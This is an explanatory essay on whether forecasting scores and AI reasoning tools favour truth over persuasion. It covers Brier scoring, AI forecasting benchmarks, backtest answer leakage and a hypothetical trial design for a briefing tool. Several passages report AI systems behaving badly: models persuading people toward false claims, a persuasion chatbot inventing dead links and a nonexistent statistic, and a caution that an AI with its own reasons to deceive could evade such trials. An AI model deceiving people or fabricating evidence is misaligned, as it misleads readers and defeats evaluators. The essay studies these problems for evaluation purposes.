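In the earlier example, the tool found an origin for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Suppose that for one community it finds an origin for only 20% of true claims and still 10% of false ones. If a claim from that community was as likely to be true as false before the search, it is still 47% likely to be true after the tool finds no origin. A reader who judges it by the general figures will put the chance at 18%.

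AI assistants already confuse missing evidence with contrary evidence. When someone asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. A tracing tool should label claims that sources contradict differently from claims it found no record of. It could also accept a dated, first-hand statement as the origin of a claim. But some witnesses can't safely give their names, and a photographer who removes her identity and location from a photo file may also remove the record that would have supported her.

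## Does scoring forecasts reward accuracy over persuasion?

Nobody can check a prediction against a record of the event beforehand, but the outcome usually shows who was right, however well anyone argued. A forecaster states a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June, and a scoring rule compares it with what happened.

### Why exaggeration costs points

The best-known rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the bill has a 70% chance of passing. If she says 70%, her score is 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, her score is 0 if it passes and 1 if it fails, so her expected score is 0.30.

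In general, someone who believes q and says p expects to lose

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from her uncertainty about the event, and the second is a penalty for misstating her belief. The penalty disappears only when p equals q, which makes this a proper scoring rule. Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If her loss were simply the distance between p and o, she would expect to lose 0.42 by stating her true belief of 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

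A contest that gives a prize only to the winner can also undo the effect of a proper scoring rule, because extreme forecasts offer the best chance of coming first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025. She could guess who would win the presidential election and base every other forecast on that guess. She would do terribly half the time, but otherwise she would probably beat everyone who had hedged.

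It also takes many questions to expose an exaggerator. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 90%. The exaggerator gets the better score on any single question 70% of the time. After 84 independent questions, he is ahead only about 2% of the time. A pundit who makes three bold predictions a year would need 28 years to make that many.

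### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It is easy to be well calibrated without knowing anything useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. His average Brier score is 0.21.

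Suppose another forecaster says 10% on three-quarters of days and 90% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. Her score is 0.09, because her forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. If she were slightly overconfident and said 5% and 95% on the same days, her calibration would be worse than the first forecaster's, but her score would be only 0.0925. A tool that ranked forecasters by calibration alone would then rank him above her.

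### How good are AI forecasters?

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuing test made up of questions that nobody could answer yet, so models couldn't have memorized the results. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, who were clearly ahead at first. In late 2025 the best model still had a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

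The institute that runs ForecastBench reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024.

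Entrants in the main ForecastBench tournament can see a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. On these questions, then, much of the models' accuracy came from the market price. The other half of the test uses economic and similar data with no market price, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on that half by May.

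The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own contest with current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, whereas the gap in the second quarter of 2025 was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Metaculus Cup in August. The best AI systems therefore forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, at least on questions resolved within months.

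### People forecasting with an AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo told to reason like a superforecaster, and another could consult a version told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group got an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

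People who used the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people who used the overconfident one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants' effects could be due to chance, even though the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its forecast of sea arrivals was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

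One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, explains part of this. Some people seem to have answered with roughly the price of a bitcoin, which is a much smaller number. People with the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, errors fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data, so this comparison is less reliable.

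The overconfident assistant therefore still seems to have helped, but its users made larger errors than the control group on the dollar-ruble exchange rate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show why either assistant worked. Talking through the numbers may have been useful even when the numbers were bad. The experiment also had no group without any AI, so the weak model may have made the control group's forecasts worse.

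This is weak evidence of a truth advantage. The overconfident assistant made mistakes, but unlike the persuaders in the quiz experiments, it wasn't meant to move anyone toward a particular wrong answer. Someone who wanted to mislead forecasters would choose which way to push their forecasts.

How people use an assistant may matter more than its quality. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had teams of three discuss questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each of the 77 people analyzed gave their own forecast. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

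| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | – | 5.5 |

People who sought confirmation from the AI forecast less accurately than people without AI, and would have scored better by answering 50% every time. An assistant that makes people surer of whatever they already thought is a symmetric tool at best. But this was a small pilot study, and Ming sorted people by style afterward instead of assigning them styles, so the differences may come from the people. In a side experiment, a somewhat larger share of people reasoned with the assistant when it refused to give answers (30% instead of 21%). But its users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or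 2 out of 10, which may discourage companies from selling it.

Human input doesn't always improve AI forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a large field experiment on retail demand in which AI alone did best on short-term, highly uncertain forecasts, while human adjustments improved long-term forecasts in stable conditions.

If many people consult similar models, they could also start making the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no clear sign that AI systems' shared errors had spread to Metaculus forecasters, though it couldn't tell which of them had used AI. These forecasters are experienced and care about their scores, so less careful users may be more exposed.

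### Questions that settle late or never

Scores arrive too late for many of the forecasts that matter most, and a correct forecast of an irreversible catastrophe may never be scored, because there may be no survivors. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

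A persuasive forecaster can benefit from a long-range forecast before it can be scored. A consultant who predicts what a market will be worth in 2040 gets paid in 2026. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, suggested training capable AI models only on old data, which would let developers test long-range forecasts against events that have since happened. This could identify methods that work over decades, but only for kinds of events that have happened before.

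### Choosing what to predict

Even a perfect scoring rule applies only to the predictions someone chooses to make. A forecaster who sticks to events that everyone considers 95% certain expects a Brier score of about 0.05. Another forecaster predicts elections that everyone else considers even, and the candidates she gives an 80% chance do win 80% of the time. She expects a worse score, 0.16, although her forecasts are far more useful. A fair comparison would score both forecasters on the same questions, or measure each against the market price.

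People can also choose which records to show. If 1,000 people each predict ten coin flips, about one will get all ten right. AI makes it easy to create 1,000 forecasters and advertise only the most successful one. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believed the story, which fits the rapid progress on public tests, but founders whose AI lost money are unlikely to mention it. Registering a forecaster before the questions open removes this problem.

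### Testing on the past

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often use backtests, which ask a model to forecast something that has already happened. But the answer can leak. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025, and that the answer is already known, can work out that it must be no, because a yes couldn't be confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers this way. Search engines can also leak later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous later.

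Even a faint memory of the outcome greatly improves a model's score. Suppose that without any such memory, a model would give a 60% probability to an event that did happen, for a squared-error loss of 0.16. If half-remembered news raises the forecast to 80%, the loss falls to 0.04. As Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, moving a forecast halfway to the truth removes three-quarters of the loss.

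The usual check for cheating is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ends, but this can't distinguish cheating from up-to-date knowledge. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions settled after that date, and four still did better on the earlier ones. These models had learned more about the months just before the cutoff, which is legitimate knowledge.

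The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 in a backtest. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, is cautious about that result because it came from a backtest. The Metaculus and main ForecastBench results don't have this weakness because the systems forecast before anyone knew the answers.

### Forecasts that change events

The Brier score's guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose a famous forecaster discusses a shaky bank. If she says it has a 50% chance of failing, nervous customers withdraw just enough money to make that true. If she says 95%, they withdraw more and make that true. Both forecasts are honest and correct, but her expected penalty is 0.25 for the first and only about 0.05 for the second, so the score rewards her for choosing the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

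Predictions may also influence individual choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which people made a choice that an AI system had supposedly predicted. Some insisted afterward that the prediction hadn't affected them, but people might say that even if it had. Forecasters can reduce the problem by keeping a forecast sealed until the event or by predicting things their audience can't influence, such as the weather. Neither approach helps with warnings about a bank, which the public wants in time to act.

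### Do audiences reward calibration?

A good score helps an honest forecaster only if it makes people listen to her. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, they tended to prefer the overconfident one. Marketplace's *It's not what you say* (2009) describes research by the psychologist Don Moore in which people forgave a confident adviser's poor record. Moore argued that competition can then push advisers to sound more and more certain.

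Feedback changes this. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with help from an adviser who was on average either 95% or 30% confident. When people saw the true weight after each guess, they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In a second study, feedback was either missing or cost something, and confident advisers were more influential whether they were right or not. People were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record, which would have exposed any overconfidence. Similarly, the AI advisers that had been wrong four times kept their influence when people didn't learn the answers.

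Forecasters can admit uncertainty without losing their audience, though. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, mostly on sports results. Everyone saw an adviser's best guess, and some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score 30 to 60 points in total. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, although not all of the differences were statistically significant.

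The studies are compatible, because an adviser who is only 30% sure seems to know little, while one who gives a sensible range seems to understand the problem. But the range had a similar effect whether the advice was good or bad. Honest forecasters can therefore express uncertainty with a range without losing influence, but a range can also make a dishonest forecast more convincing, so people need forecasters' track records to tell who is honest.

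### Making the record visible

Several sites now track forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* gives the major AI models the same instructions, asks them most of the platform's open questions, and updates their ranking as the answers become known. AI Forecast Ledger, which publishes *The Wire* (2026), tracks predictions about AI and has pages for individual forecasters and archived copies of the sources it quotes. The copies preserve what people said even if they later edit it, but someone still has to turn a remark like "the bubble will burst soon" into a claim with a date before it can be scored.

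People have to visit these sites to benefit from them, and Sah's results suggest that few will check the records of the forecasters who sound most certain. Showing a forecaster's record beside each new prediction, as Forethought proposes, would bring readers closer to the condition in which feedback was free. It is still unclear whether seeing a score works as well as watching an adviser fail, and an experiment comparing the two would help.

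Scoring AI forecasters is also difficult because companies replace their models every few months. By the time enough questions have resolved to judge a model, many of its users will have moved to a newer one with little track record.

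## How can a proposed tool be judged before it is built?

Developers can try out most reasoning aids before writing any software. For example, a team that wants to show forecasters' records beside their predictions could test the idea on mock pages. There is no standard method for judging in advance whether a tool will favor truth, but several recent works supply parts of one.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a test for AI tools that help people check claims. People are randomly assigned to practice with the tool, practice without it, or do something unrelated. After a delay, they all judge new claims without AI help. The test would detect a tool that improves people's answers while they use it but weakens their own judgment. Trattner cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' math practice but lowered their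 later unaided scores. But the test doesn't compare how much a tool helps true and false claims. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets out conditions under which people are justified in relying on AI, but describes itself as "normative rather than fully operationalised".

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed the closest thing to a standard measure, a score for how much more a judge believes a truthful AI than a lying one. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of how to guard against tools that mislead without being detected. A team can still combine the available parts into a five-step process, although nobody seems to have tested the combination.

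### Where would the advantage come from?

Suppose a charity wants to build a briefing tool for town meetings. The charity and its results are imaginary. A resident enters a claim, such as "accidents on Mill Street fell after the bus lane opened", and the tool writes a one-page case for it from the town's public records. A program confirms that every quotation and figure appears in the records, and the tool's instructions forbid misleading arguments. Other residents read the page before the meeting.

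Step one is to ask why such a tool would help a true claim more than a false one.

| Source of the advantage | Example | If a dishonest group runs the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ground truth | The outcome of a forecast | Remains |
| An informed opponent | A debater who has read the same documents | Remains if the audience still hears the opponent |
| A check cheaper than the lie | A proof checker, or a search for a quotation | Remains if the audience can repeat the check |
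| The maker's goodwill | An instruction to be truthful | Disappears |

A tool's operators can do a lot to keep it accurate, as long as they want to. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, 5.9% of its claims in favor of conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8% in the experiment without that instruction. But they called the instruction a proof of concept, not a robust defense against determined misuse.

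A dishonest group could also remove the checker or the opponent from its own copy, but its audience could notice, for example by searching the records for a quotation and not finding it. By contrast, readers can't tell from a page whether its author's instructions included a line about honesty.

The briefing tool has an easy check and a maker who means well, but it has no opponent to challenge it, and later events won't settle most of the claims. The charity should therefore expect it to stop invented evidence but not selective quotation.

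### A trial with a stand-in

The second step is to run a cheap trial in which a person or an existing AI model stands in for the tool. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) recommends having people play the part of AI systems, so that researchers can study how humans respond before the technology exists. This adapts the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person operates what looks like a machine, except that participants know a person is playing the AI.

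An existing model is now usually a better stand-in for a proposed tool than a person is, because people find it harder to argue for something they don't believe. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers who had to argue against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. When they argued for their own first answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. A trial with human stand-ins would therefore probably overstate the truth advantage of a tool that argues for either side equally readily. The human advisers also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

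The charity writes 40 pairs of opposite claims about other towns, on questions that the records settle. With only three or four pairs, the result could depend on a few unusual topics. For each reader, the charity randomly picks a pair and then either the true or the false claim from it. An existing model writes the page, and staff check the quotations by hand. Readers rate the claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

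The questions must not be too easy. Jones and colleagues first gave their 30 questions to 90 students, who got 47% right, and the charity could test its questions in a similar way. The readers should also resemble the residents who will use the tool. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of those below it. If so, the results of a trial on law students might not apply to a town meeting.

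### How many readers?

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a formula that is easy to remember. The number of people in each group is

n = 16s² / d²

where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. With this many people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

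The 16 comes from the uncertainty in the difference between two averages, which is s√(2/n). According to *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, the real difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times this uncertainty. A result must exceed 1.96 times the uncertainty to count as more than chance, and the extra 0.84 means that four trials in five will exceed that threshold. Solving for n gives 15.7s²/d², and Lehr rounds the 15.7 up to 16.

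Suppose the charity wants to detect a truth advantage of 5 points, and changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points. The charity would need 16 × 625 / 25 = 400 readers for true claims and 400 for false ones. A standard deviation of 25 is slightly cautious, because the margins of error that Costello and colleagues reported imply values between about 16 and 24, if their groups were equal in size.

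The charity may also need control groups of readers who rate a claim twice without seeing a page, because some people move toward the truth just by thinking again. If that raises belief in true claims by 1 point and lowers belief in false ones by 1 point, the tool's advantage will look 2 points too large. Control groups remove this error but make the trial much bigger, because the charity has to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that with the same total number of people, such a comparison has twice the standard error. Restoring the original precision takes four times as many people in total, or 800 in each of four groups.

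| Truth advantage to detect | Readers per group, without controls | Total | Readers per group, with controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5 points | 400 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 8,900 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Jones and colleagues paid participants $16.50 an hour in their last experiment. At that rate, ten-minute sessions would cost $2,200 for 800 readers and $8,800 for 3,200, which is little compared with the cost of building most software. A team that added controls but kept 400 people per group would have only about a 51% chance of detecting the 5-point advantage. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates the same drop. It also warns against the common shortcut of concluding that a tool affects true and false claims differently because its effect is statistically significant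 only for the true ones. The difference between the two effects needs its own test.

A result close to zero also does not prove that a tool is symmetric. The first conspiracy experiment had 1,092 participants and found a difference of 1.5 points in favor of the conspiracy theories, but it could rule out only differences larger than about 4 points.

The charity decides to skip the controls. Belief moves toward the tool's side by 14 points when the claim is true and by 8 points when it is false. True claims therefore have an advantage of 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

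### A user who wants to mislead

So far, staff have used the tool as its makers intended. In step three, the charity recruits 100 people to write pages with it and pays them according to how much the pages shift readers' beliefs. Half the writers get true claims and half get false ones. The charity offers both groups the same bonus, because otherwise a difference in effort could be mistaken for a difference in the tool. Writers may reword the claim, choose which records to upload, and rerun the tool until they like the result.

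With new readers, belief moves 15 points toward true claims and 12 toward false ones, so the advantage has fallen to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The most successful liars use paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Every figure on one page passes the automatic check. The page correctly reports that accidents on a street fell by 40% in the year after a bus lane opened, but leaves out that the street was closed for five months of that year.

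Having staff read the pages for misleading passages would be an unreliable substitute for measuring belief. When two researchers on Jones's team independently looked for misleading statements in conversations, their agreement was only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The charity responds by adding a second copy of the model as an opponent. This copy receives all the town's records on the subject, including any the user didn't upload, and writes a short reply that appears below the first page. A dishonest user would cut off the reply, so the town clerk has to send out both parts together. In a new trial with the same incentives, belief moves 13 points toward true claims and 5 toward false ones.

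### Selecting for pages that win

If residents like the tool, its developers will probably make it more persuasive, whether or not they mean to favor truth. Step four is therefore to optimize the tool for winning and check whether the advantage grows or shrinks.

To judge a tool before it is built, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring how persuasive each AI system is on average, across true and false answers, and checking whether the more persuasive systems also have a larger truth advantage. In their small trial with an AI judge, the advantage grew with persuasiveness in debate but showed no clear trend in consultancy. It also grew when the judge read one argument and couldn't reply, so they suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

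The charity has the model write 16 drafts of each page and each reply, and an AI reader chooses the most convincing draft. Testing people at every stage would be expensive, since detecting a 4-point change in the advantage between two stages takes 1,250 readers in each of four groups. The decision depends mostly on how the tool behaves after optimization, so the charity uses AI readers to look for a trend across stages and pays 1,600 people to read the final versions.

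| Version, after choosing from 16 drafts | Movement toward true claims | Movement toward false claims | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reply | 18 points | 19 points | −1 |
| With a reply | 16 points | 9 points | 7 |

Without a reply, the tool has become more persuasive but lost its advantage, most of which it keeps when there is a reply. Choosing among drafts is much milder than training, so the charity would have to repeat this step with whatever method it eventually used. If it trained the tool against an AI judge, it would also need to repeat the audit comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's.

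### Who would use it?

The fifth step is to estimate who would adopt the tool and compare the share of honest use with the break-even share. The break-even share is 9/25, or 36%, for the version with a reply and 19/37, or 51%, without one.

The charity opens a waiting list in three towns and investigates the first 100 claims submitted. It finds that 58 are true and 30 are false, and it can't settle the other 12. About two-thirds of the settled claims are true, but many of the false ones come from campaign groups with long mailing lists. If a false claim reaches 250 readers on average and a true one reaches 150, true claims account for 54% of readings.

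At that share, the version with a reply would move people 4.4 points toward the truth per reading, and the version without one would move them 0.9 points. The second version would start moving people away from the truth if the honest share fell by 3 percentage points.

Some people who want to mislead will avoid a tool that prints a reply and use an ordinary chatbot instead. This would improve the tool's record without reducing falsehoods in the town, so the charity shouldn't count it as a benefit. Honest residents may stay away too. Forethought notes that tools like this are most valuable when they reach many people, but that most people won't care enough to look for them. It suggests, among other things, building them into services people already use, as the clerk's mailing does.

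The charity decides to build just the version with a reply and to offer it only where the clerk agrees to send both parts. Every few months, it will check a sample of claims and count their readers, and it will withdraw the tool if the honest share comes close to 36%.

### A chatbot about AI risk

In practice, teams can end up with much less evidence. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), Mikhail Samin announced a chatbot meant to convince people that AI is likely to kill everyone. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Users enter their reasons for doubt, the chatbot answers them, and users then rate how helpful the message was from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46, with a median of 5.

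These ratings might show that the chatbot is persuasive, but not whether it would be less persuasive if its claims were false. They are weak even as a measure of persuasion. At least one person gave a zero because they already agreed, and Samin worried that people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. One commenter recommended asking people the same question before and after, which would fix the first problem. Another asked whether AI would do better at convincing people that AI is *not* a big risk, which is the comparison that step two requires.

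Commenters also disagreed about whether the chatbot was symmetric. One asked whether the same method could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines. Samin replied that the chatbot did depend on being right, because nearly all its conversations were about the actual arguments and it made valid ones. But he worried that someone could change its instructions to make it argue for anything, so he shared them only with a few organizations he trusted. A critic answered that anyone with this worry probably shouldn't have made the tool.

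Another commenter thought this standard would rule out almost every useful tool. The commenter wanted to judge a tool by whether it is as useful for falsehood as for truth, not by whether someone could use it for falsehood. By that test, the chatbot might argue in ways that favor truth even if someone could easily use its code for one that doesn't. Samin replied that the change would be easy to make.

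The defender is right that possible misuse doesn't prove symmetry. But Samin's reason for secrecy implies that much of any advantage the tool gives truth comes from its maker's goodwill, the one source that disappears when someone else runs it. The critic's conclusion doesn't follow either, because an honest owner can do good with a tool that would be harmful in other hands. Keeping these instructions private may also withhold little from propagandists, since Costello and colleagues made standard models argue effectively for conspiracy theories just by telling them to.

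A simpler check could also have caught some of the chatbot's errors. One commenter found that it had cited dead links and a nonexistent statistic. Samin acknowledged that the chatbot invented links and said the site warned users about this, but denied that the chatbot distorted facts to favor its own side. A program that opened each link would have caught the dead ones, whichever side they supported.

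Even a two-sided trial couldn't settle whether this chatbot favors truth, because nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone. If the chatbot argued better for the danger than against it, the reason might be that the danger is real, or that Samin put more work into that side's instructions. He could test the method on settled questions, with equal effort on both sides, but he would have to assume that the results carried over to the question of AI risk.

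### Swapping the names

Testers can detect some failures without knowing the correct answers. In a flip test, which Forethought proposes for AI systems, testers present the same case twice and change only the organization, ideology or client involved. If the system treats the two versions differently, it is probably biased. A related test changes the user's opinion to check whether the system tells people what they want to hear.

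The charity could submit 200 requests about rents as a landlords' association and the same 200 as a tenants' association. If the tool adds a warning to 60 of the landlords' pages and 30 of the tenants', the charity can see that something is wrong without knowing the right rent policy.

A flip test measures whether a tool treats both sides equally, not whether it is accurate, so a tool that accepted every false claim from both sides would pass. Swapping names can also change the facts. If one party voted for a budget and the other voted against it, a good tool should give a different verdict when the names in a claim about the vote are swapped. Testers can avoid this by inventing parties, but an invented party won't trigger a prejudice that the model has learned about a real one. Developers may also train a tool to pass the flip tests they expect, so Forethought suggests changing the evaluation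 methods from time to time.

### What trials miss

Small trials are too short for people to adapt. The people the charity paid to lie had a few days to learn what works, while a real campaign would have years. Readers also change, sometimes for the better. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI had no clear advantage when it was right in its first conversation with people who got no feedback. It persuaded 65% of them when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, but the gap grew over the next few conversations. A trial with one page per reader could therefore make a tool look better or worse than it will be in regular use.

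Trials like these also depend on models arguing for whichever side testers assign. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that this only simulates dishonesty. An AI system with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently, and the trial would not reveal the difference.

Testers have to know the right answers already, but people most want a reasoning tool when they don't know them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that a method might work well only on subjects with known answers. The charity's trial used only questions that the records answer, so it might not show how well the tool works on the 12 claims the charity couldn't settle. The charity could partly address this by testing the tool on claims about the coming year and waiting for the results.

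On contested questions, people may reject the answer key or deny that the question is settled. For scoring claims in such areas, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources they trust, or marking the claims as controversial. Testers could adapt the first idea by scoring a tool against each side's preferred sources and counting an advantage only if it appears under both. This would leave out the questions on which the two sets of sources disagree, which are often the ones people argue about. Whoever writes the answer key can also bias the test, so a tool's maker shouldn't write it alone. Forethought recommends that organizations with good incentives but little money focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.
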